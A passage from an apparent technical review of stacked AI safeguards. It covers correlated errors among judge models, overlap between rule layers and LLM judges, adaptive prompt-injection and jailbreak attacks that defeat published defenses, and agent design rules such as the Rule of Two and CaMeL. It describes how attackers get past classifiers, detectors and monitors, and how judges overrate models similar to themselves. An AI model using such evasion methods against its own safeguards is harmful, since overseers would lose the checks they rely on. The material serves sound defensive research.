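Other programming tasks show similar results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to 224 contest-style problems from twelve models. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Mixing models helped much more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

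### Models that choose the same wrong answer

A judge model assesses text instead of writing programs, so tests of how models answer questions are closer to its task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the second, whose questions mostly have more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

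Models agreed more when they came from the same company and when they were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy with about 5 points more. Two accurate models from different companies may therefore make more similar mistakes than two less accurate ones.

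These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They don't measure how often both get the same question wrong, which determines a joint miss rate, so they are not correlations between safeguards. A layer that either blocks or allows an action has only one way to miss it, so two such layers that both miss an action always make the same error. Comparing the models with a random baseline also favors the claim of shared error, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to pick them.

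Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is closer to a stack of layers because it measures how often many models give the same verdict on one case. In the simulation, 20 models rated résumés for the same job, and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its model's list. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those résumés were presumably poor matches that every firm should reject, so not all of the gap is error. Still, the 20 models gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

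When models agree on wrong answers, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

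A stack can use that knowledge by letting any one model block an action. If the questions were harmful actions, a stack of all 15 models would miss only 1.6% of them, though it would also raise more false alarms, as this rule usually does.

### Judges that share an agent's mistakes

Shared errors also matter when one model checks another's work, because a judge is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. They found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones.

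Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this effect with a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the agreement they observe with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

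similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent models would, and positive for models that make similar mistakes. The calculation uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, so two models with nearly the same probabilities still count as similar when their top answers differ.

Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlations between similarity and marks were between 0.35 and 0.65. In one example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of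 the test (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured similarity between models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. This is evidence against the hope that better models will make more independent judges. But the study covers multiple-choice tests and models from early 2025 or before, and it shows only that similarity and favorable marks are correlated. To show that one causes the other, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

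### Rules and judges checking the same actions

Yang directly measured the overlap in errors among five safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions. The test set contains 1,119 actions, mostly commands and pieces of code written as test cases: 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 should only get a warning. One safeguard is a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four are judge models, namely Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Each judge received the action without its human-written description, which often revealed the correct answer.

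A layer could block an action, allow it, allow it with a warning or send it to a human for review. No human took part in the study, so Yang scored the results twice, counting "review" as a catch in one tally and as a miss in the other. With review as a catch, two pairs of layers came out very differently:

| Pair | Missed separately | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
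| Rules and the Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The Haiku judge missed 29 of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, almost half. The rules missed only 7 of those 59, or 12%, about the same as their overall miss rate. A developer who looked only at the separate miss rates would choose the two judges, since each one alone misses less than the rules.

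### How many layers a stack is worth

To compare stacks, Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would miss as much as the stack does, if each had the stack's typical miss rate. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean: multiply the miss rates of the k layers and take the k-th root. Since n independent layers would miss gⁿ of cases,

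equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the Haiku and Opus judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so the calculation is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. A developer who runs both judges therefore gets the protection of about 1.3 layers. The same calculation for the rules and Opus gives 2.06.

Other combinations follow the same pattern. The next figures count "review" as a miss:

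| Stack | Harmful actions that all layers missed, of 560 | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| The three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and any one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rules combined with any single judge missed fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. Adding the rules to the four judges cut the number of harmful actions missed by all of them from 19 to 2, although two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

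The measure can mislead if the layers differ greatly in quality. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97, which looks like near-independence. But such a pair would score at least 1.83 even if the blocklist missed everything the judge missed. The poor layer raises g so much that the judge's own low miss rate looks like the work of almost two layers. Yang therefore reports this lowest possible score, the floor, beside each result:

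floor = ln(lowest separate miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 for two equally good layers. When review counted as a miss, the floor was between 1.01 and 1.09 for the main rule layer paired with each judge, so these pairs' scores near 2 mean that their misses overlapped little.

A high score also doesn't mean that a stack is safe. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful actions would score exactly 2 and let a quarter of them through.

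### What a layer adds to a stack

Even with no attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions (46 of 87) in one of Yang's three collections, compared with about 6% in each of the other two. The collection with the high miss rate covers areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains. The 6% figures are also too favorable, because Yang's project had tuned the rules on one of those two collections and patched them after finding gaps with the other. A layer that misses half of all harmful actions will stop only about half of those another layer lets through, even if the two layers' errors are completely independent.

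Yang tested a pack of extra rules for cloud systems. It cut the rule layer's separate miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with review counted as a miss. But when Yang added the improved rules to each possible stack of three judges, they caught exactly the same leaks as the old rules. On the cloud collection, with review counted as a catch, the pack stopped 17 more harmful actions, but all four judges had already caught every one of them.

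By contrast, the crude blocklist was by far the worst layer, yet across the four possible stacks of three judges it caught nine harmful actions that had got past all three. By the same count, the main rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. These totals can include the same action more than once because it may get past several stacks.

A layer's miss rate on its own therefore did not predict how much it would add to a stack. This result comes from one rule pack tested on one main collection, so it does not show that extra rules are usually redundant. A developer can check whether a proposed layer is redundant by testing it on the cases the existing stack misses, which takes little more work than testing the layer alone.

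The rules and the judges also shared few false alarms. Of 246 harmless actions, the rules wrongly flagged 17, and each of the four main judges flagged at most one of those 17. This is a drawback because combining the layers that complement each other best at catching harm may produce almost as many false alarms as the layers' separate totals added together.

### Different companies and unproven independence

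Using judges from different companies helped little. With "review" counted as a miss, pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge were worth 1.34 to 1.44. Yang doesn't attribute the difference to the change of company, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version or settings. DeepSeek, a judge from a third company with full records, was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers when paired with each of the other four judges. Its pairing with GPT-5.5 was worth only 1.26, which is within the range for two Claude judges.

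Hard cases account for part of the overlap, but Yang could not establish how much. The share ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers were used to measure difficulty and how "review" was counted. Yang also tested the suspicion that disguised commands deceive several judges at once, but at a given level of difficulty, they got past two judges together less often than plain commands did.

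Yang's test did not show that the rules and the judges are independent. Before collecting new verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang set a standard for independence: the odds that one layer misses a case should differ by less than a factor of two depending on whether the other layer misses it. None of the four pairs met this standard after correction for multiple tests, and most had too few joint misses to decide. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the plausible range for this odds ratio ran from about a third to ten.

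All four pairs passed a looser test, a correlation φ below 0.30. Yang discarded this test because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges whose misses clearly overlapped, also passed it. Yang detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, but this does not show that there was none.

Only one of Yang's test sets came from outside the project that built the rules. This harder set, from another research team, contains 558 risky snippets of shell commands. The rules missed 431 of them and the judges missed between 336 and 407, so every layer missed more than half. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules and a judge therefore still overlapped less than two judges did on unfamiliar data, but they were no longer nearly independent.

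Nobody had adapted any of the cases in these experiments to get past the layers. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write a harmful action that matches none of them.

### Counting a request for human review

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human, while the rules and the Claude judges sent between 2 and 17 each. The decision to count these as catches or misses changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time making GPT-5.5 look better when review counted as a catch:

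| What Yang measured | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's separate miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
| GPT-5.5's correlation φ with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25, the weakest | At least 0.33, in line with the rest |
| Comparisons in which a rule and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions caught by adding GPT-5.5 to the Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
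| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang calls all five changes reversals, which is a little strong for the last two. A fourth judge that catches 13 more cases instead of 21 is still useful. The change in the miss rate is much more serious, because a developer choosing one judge would pick GPT-5.5 based on the first tally but have little reason to prefer it based on the second.

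The 12 out of 12 result in the comparisons between pairs came from one collection. The advantage largely disappeared on the cloud collection, where the rules were weak, and Yang withdrew it as a general finding.

GPT-5.5's miss rate depends on what human reviewers do with the actions it sends them. If they stop every harmful one, it misses only 1.4%. If no one is available and the actions go ahead, it misses 9.8%. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. At that rate, reviewers would stop about 6 of the 47 harmful actions sent to them, and the combined miss rate would be about 8.7%. People might do better with actions that a judge has already marked as doubtful, especially if they see few of them, but Yang's data cannot show whether they would.

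### Models that change during a test

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 throughout, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each response. Someone who logged only the model they had requested would have attributed all the verdicts to Opus 5.

The switch also affected the two collections unevenly. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud collection but only 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules, so a difference between the collections could partly reflect a difference between models. Yang had expected changes to be rare and planned to keep only the verdicts from the more common version. That would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the verdicts and also reported the two versions separately. The rules showed little overlap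 with either version.

Model versions can differ a great deal as judges. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless ones. The older Sonnet 4.6, in a later run with fixed versions, missed only 21 harmful actions but raised 76 false alarms. Results can also vary under the same version name. An earlier set of verdicts, also recorded as Sonnet 4.6 but collected with different instructions and larger batches, had 38 misses and only 6 false alarms.

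The overlap was more stable than the miss rates. In the run with fixed versions, two judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. Both results were close to the original figures. A developer can therefore put more trust in a finding that two judges overlap than in the miss rate of either judge. The miss rates need to be measured again whenever the model or its instructions change.

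## Experiments with attackers who adapt

Yang's test cases were fixed. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defense and changes the attack to suit it, so each layer faces cases chosen because that layer might miss them. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, this kind of change in the cases raised the joint miss rate of two layers from 8.3% to 83%.

A fixed test set makes a defense look stronger than it is, for two reasons. Its attacks are usually older than the defense, so the developers may have trained the defense on them or on similar ones. The attacks also never change, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It blocked all 100 prompts that contained a ready-made attack string, but none of the 100 that an automated search had tailored.

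### Twelve defenses attacked one at a time

In the broadest test of this problem, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defenses. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some add reminders to the prompt or train the model on known attacks. Others put a separate detector before or after the model, or run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

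The team used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search guided by a language model, and manual attacks by people. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The attackers reached more than 90% of their goals against most of the defenses.

The table shows some results for agents doing simulated office and travel tasks. The figures are the shares of the attacker's goals reached, first with a fixed attack and then with an automated search of up to 800 tries per goal.

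| Defense | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26%, 94% | 0%, 75% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28%, 90% | 0%, 56% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% |

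The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, but the adaptive search reached three quarters of its goals against the same undefended model. A developer who tested only with the fixed attack would conclude that this model needs no extra layers, and would have no way to rank the six defenses.

Spotlighting and PIGuard each cut the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% of goals to about half, although Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would overcome this. PIGuard was also the defense that best resisted attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

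Knowing the defense made the attacks more successful. Against a Llama model protected by MELON, the search achieved 76% of the attacker's goals without any information about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON works.

People did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while in each scenario at least one person succeeded. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

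The competition also shows why it matters whether a success rate is measured per attempt or per goal. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. But if each attempt independently has a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Nasr and colleagues measured their attacks only against individual defenses. They say the attacks kept working when they combined several guardrails, but they give no figures. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because planted text cannot change such a plan and this design would have blocked most of the attacks.

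### Retests in 2026

Later studies confirm that fixed tests overstate how well defenses work, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested published defenses with two small open models. With one model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over the defenses, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign (a model trained to resist injection) were among the strongest defenses in the fixed test, but adaptive attacks against them succeeded up to 50% of the time. These rates are well below those of Nasr and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and attackers, so the lower rates don't show that the defenses have improved.

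The attacker's ability can matter as much as the defense. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that fixed attacks stopped working on leading models by mid-2025 and that recent Gemini models resist nearly all the attacks collected from a large public competition. The team had groups of AI agents search for injections in 100 simulated scenarios. Agents running on any of three older Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded against it in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full 320. Three open-weight models withstood all 150 tries in only 1 to 5 of the 100 scenarios.

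A tester with only the older models would have reported a perfect score for Gemini 4 Argon. However, the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and a model might be more suspicious of dangerous ones. The team also switched off every defense outside the Gemini models, so the main results cover only one layer, the model's own training. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should perhaps not rely on that layer alone and recommend a full stack of defenses. In a side test with the outside defenses on, a different attacker reached 6 of 80 goals against an older Gemini model within 25 tries. The two tests differ too much to show how much those defenses contributed.

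Fixed-rule layers have faced fewer adaptive tests. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn that most of the evidence for such layers comes from the kind of fixed benchmark that made the 12 defenses look strong. They retested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The lower adaptive figure is not very reassuring, because an attacker can always go back to the fixed attack if it works better. It mainly suggests that this adaptive attack, a single handwritten template tried on a small model, was weak. For agents that browse the web, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise describes adaptive testing as limited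 in scope.

### Attacks on combinations

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested many combinations of safeguards for chatbots, using 19 attacks and 15 defenses. Their most secure recommended combination has two input classifiers, a step that modifies the prompt and three output classifiers. It cut attack success by an average of 97%. With two newer models, it cut attack success by 100% and 96%, and blocked about 8% of harmless requests chosen to sound risky.

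Even in this test, the layers missed some of the same attacks. One output classifier cut attack success by 67% and another by 71%. Together they cut it by 84%, whereas they would have cut it by roughly 90% if their misses had been independent.

Luo and Han selected their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may leave out attacks aimed at particular defenses. They argue that choosing attacks to suit each defense could have looked like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack on every defense would have taken too many resources. Their 97% figure therefore applies to attackers who have not adapted to the stack.

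*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) used an adaptive attacker that tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's instructions and revised its approach after every round of ten attempts. Five defenses, tested separately, all allowed a near-total leak within 300 rounds. With the same five combined, only 23 of 5,000 attempts over 500 rounds leaked anything, and none of the 23 revealed a secret. This is good evidence that weak layers can form a stronger defense together even when the attacker adapts, though it comes from a single long run against one model.

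The team's other main result was that a fixed-rule filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, had no leaks in 15,000 attempts, whether alone or with the other layers. This is less informative than it looks because the scoring program also detected leaks by looking for text from the instructions. A reply that revealed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Swept AI, the company behind the study, also sells tools for verifying such defenses.

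*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a three-step defense for AI systems that answer medical questions. Attacks aimed at one of the steps succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. An attacker who could rewrite the text up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defense. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline of input and output classifiers that stopped every ordinary attack on a set of dangerous requests. An attack that targeted the pipeline's layers in stages got 71% of those requests through.

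### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

None of these studies compared the success of an attack on a whole stack with a prediction from attacks on its separate layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed did, using two open chat models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. They put seven layers around each model and tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests, which they treated as the attacker's goals. They distinguish three quantities:

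- **Goal overlap:** whether an attacker can reach the same goals past each layer when free to write a different attack for each one.
- **Input overlap:** whether two layers miss the same piece of text. Only this quantity belongs in the formula for the joint miss rate.
- **Stack success:** how many goals an attacker reaches against the assembled stack.

In the office example, the attacker's goal is to obtain the contract. Suppose one email gets past the input classifier and a different one gets past the output classifier. Goal overlap is then complete, because the attacker could obtain the contract past either layer if it were the only one. But the stack still protects the contract if no single email gets past both. Even if two layers rarely miss the same email in a test, an attacker who works on the whole stack may find one that both miss.

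The next table shows how each layer performed when it was the only defense around Vicuna. The attack figures are shares of 300 attempts (three runs over 100 goals), and the last column is the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Layer | How it works | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
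| Anomaly check | Blocks text with odd surface features | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Classifies the model's internal state early in its processing | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Does the same halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
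| Guard model | A separate model classifies prompts and replies | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Against the first attack, the guard model accounted for nearly all of the protection, and the perturbation vote helped a little. The other five layers made no detectable difference. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording but none of the tailored versions.

A grading model classified each reply as harmful or not, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same reply. One of the two researchers therefore labeled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. Using those labels raised the success rates by at most six percentage points and did not change the conclusions about overlap.

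### A control run with no defense

Alotaibi and Ahmed first measured how much two runs of the same attack agree when there is no defense, so that they could interpret goal overlap. The runs tended to succeed on the same goals, with an average correlation φ of 0.62. Any two layers would therefore appear to share weaknesses in this kind of test, even if neither had any effect.

For pairs of layers that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest value was only 0.03 above the control average and fell within the range of the control's three values, 0.56 to 0.66. The experiment therefore found no evidence that any two layers shared weaknesses beyond what the goals and the attack produced by themselves. The layers were still not independent, because a φ of about 0.6 is far from zero.

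As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty between the goals accounted for most of the correlation (71% by one method and 83% by another).

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven layers the same 800 attack prompts to measure input overlap. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the prompts and always passed on the model's own reply, so their φ of exactly 1 is not evidence of a shared weakness. Two more layers passed on the model's own reply for nearly all the prompts.

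The middle probe had the opposite problem around Llama-2. It blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A high block rate can be as misleading as a high φ. Running the same prompts with no defense exposes both problems.

### The assembled stack

A developer with only separate test results might predict that an attacker can reach a goal past the whole stack if separate attacks had reached it past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with direct attacks on assembled stacks around Vicuna:

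| Stack | Goals reached, predicted | Goals reached, measured | Goals reached past the best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly check and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

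The prediction was too optimistic for every stack without the guard model. The six-layer stack beat its best layer by about 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17, and none of the four pairs beat its better layer. With the guard model, so few attacks succeeded that the differences between success rates of 2% and 3% could easily be chance.

The six-layer stack around Llama-2 showed the same kind of gap. Attacks were predicted to succeed on 1.3% of goals but succeeded on 6.3%, which was no better than the 5.3% for the best layer alone.

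Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, which separate tests cannot detect, but luck in the separate attacks could account for much of it. Two runs against undefended Vicuna each reach about 74% of goals, and with a φ of 0.62, about 67% of goals are reached in both. Treating these runs as tests of two layers would therefore predict that 67% of goals get through the pair, although there are no layers and the true figure is 74%. Three of the four pairs in the table follow this pattern closely. Whatever the cause, a developer who counts only the goals reached in every separate test will overestimate how well the stack protects the system.

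Luck cannot explain the gap in false refusals, because harmless requests involve no attack. Tested one at a time, the seven layers refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone, and it refused those 23 in all three runs. Two of the layers change the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398.

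Everyday users would probably get fewer refusals, because both sets consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Even so, adding six layers to the guard model was a very bad trade. It raised refusals of the harmless requests from 26% to 83% and gave no measurable extra protection against the attack.

### A second kind of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests of single layers with a different kind of attack, in which a language model writes and revises the prompts. This attack typically had 24 tries per goal, compared with 720 for the first. It succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, up from 3% for the first attack, although its success rates against the other layers were much lower, as one would expect with fewer tries.

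The guard appeared to stop nearly everything in the first test but made little difference in the second, where 81% of attempts failed against it and 78% failed with no defense at all. Alotaibi and Ahmed base their claim that the guard is still useful on the 81% figure.

The refusal prompt did the reverse. It was useless against the first attack, which succeeded 75% of the time, but it held the second attack to a 7% success rate, the lowest of any layer. A stack containing both the guard model and the refusal prompt might therefore resist both attacks, which neither layer did alone. A developer who tested only one kind of attack would have discarded one of these two layers. The combination still needs a direct test, because these figures come from attacks on single layers and the second attack might have succeeded more often with more tries.

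### From old models to current agents

Researchers can measure overlap only if attacks sometimes succeed. Llama-2 refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna, and the first attack achieved only about 15% of its goals against Llama-2 with no defense. The control φ then varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, too widely to serve as a baseline for comparing layers. Luo and Han left the most advanced models out of their main tests partly because almost every attack on them failed in pilot runs. The method therefore works best on weak defenses, although developers most need to know about overlap in strong ones.

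The exact figures differ even between two models from the same year. Difficulty explained 71% of the correlation between layers around Vicuna but 34% around Llama-2. On identical prompts, the perturbation vote reduced attack success for Vicuna but not for Llama-2. There is therefore no reason to expect a six-layer stack around a current model to let through 57% of attacks, or to beat its best layer by 7 points.

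The lessons about method are more likely to hold. Predictions from separate tests were too optimistic on both models, and a layer's apparent strength depended heavily on the attack. Kurakin and colleagues found the same dependence in a model released in 2026. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a layer that withstands an attack may still have weaknesses that the attacker did not find within the budget.

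The results are harder to apply to agents. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker was a user asking a chatbot for harmful text, and the stack had none of the permission checks or egress filters that can block an agent's actions. None of these studies measured whether the small overlap Yang found between rules and judge models would stay small against an attacker who studies both.

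## Layers that enforce fixed rules and what they guarantee

The learned layers' failure rates in the attack studies depended heavily on the attacker. A fixed rule can hold even when an attacker fools the model completely, because ordinary code makes the decision. Memory-safe programming languages offer a comparable guarantee by ruling out a whole class of software flaws.

A mail server that accepts only recipients inside the company would not send the draft contract to a stranger, but it would also refuse the user's reply to the supplier. More complex designs are meant to block the leak but allow the reply.

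### Permissions and sandboxes

The oldest approach is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. A login alone doesn't achieve this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may open a system without settling which actions the agent is authorized to take there. The login that lets the assistant read the supplier's emails probably also lets it delete messages and search for contracts. A developer could instead issue a credential that allows the assistant only to read this week's messages from the supplier and to send messages to Mike. With that credential, the assistant can't fetch the contract, whatever it reads.

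A sandbox applies the same idea to running software. It is a closed environment with its own files and limited network access, so a fooled agent can damage only what is inside. This guarantee holds only if the sandbox has no security flaws, and real sandboxes have had them.

Developers usually have to set an agent's permissions before they know its task. An assistant that may need any email for any purpose needs access to the whole mailbox, so least privilege restricts it very little.

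### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He points out that an agent with all three can follow planted instructions to find private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows every planted instruction.

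The office assistant has all three, and a single tool can supply them. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a code-sharing site, that could read public comments from anyone, read private code and publish changes. External communication is also harder to block than it sounds, because even a link the agent offers the user can carry data out. Willison has little faith in detectors that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

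Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, for example with human approval. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant similar to the one in the office example. Without A, the assistant processes only emails from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without B, it works in a test environment with no sensitive data. Without C, it sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The last version suits the supplier task, because Mike is a trusted recipient and the stranger is not.

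In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) objected that combining A and C can cause harm even without B. An assistant that reads outsiders' emails and can edit the company's public website might publish an attacker's text there without accessing anything private. Meta accepted the objection and changed a diagram that had marked such pairs as safe. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most severe outcomes, not as sufficient security.

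The rule guarantees something only if code keeps the assistant from having the third property. If the assistant has all three and a person approves its drafts, protection depends entirely on that person. Meta mentions users who confirm a warning blindly, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

### Planning before reading

The Rule of Two treats an agent as a single unit. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting it into two models, and CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on that idea. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A privileged model receives only trusted instructions and writes a program for the whole task. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. For the supplier request, the program might contain these steps:

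1. Search the mailbox for this week's emails from the supplier.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find the link to the price page.
3. Open the link.
4. Ask the quarantined model to summarize the emails and the page.
5. Send the summary to Mike.

The privileged model writes all five steps before any email is opened. An interpreter made of ordinary code then runs them and stores each result where the privileged model cannot see it. If an email contains an instruction to forward the draft contract, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a wrong link or summary. The assistant never searches for contracts because no step in the program does so.

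Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*. The agent's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If the plan contains branches, untrusted data may determine which one the interpreter takes, but it cannot add a new branch.

### Tracking where data came from

Control-flow integrity does not protect the contents of the planned steps. In step 2, planted text could make the quarantined model return a link that contains private text from the emails, and step 3 would send that text to the attacker's website.

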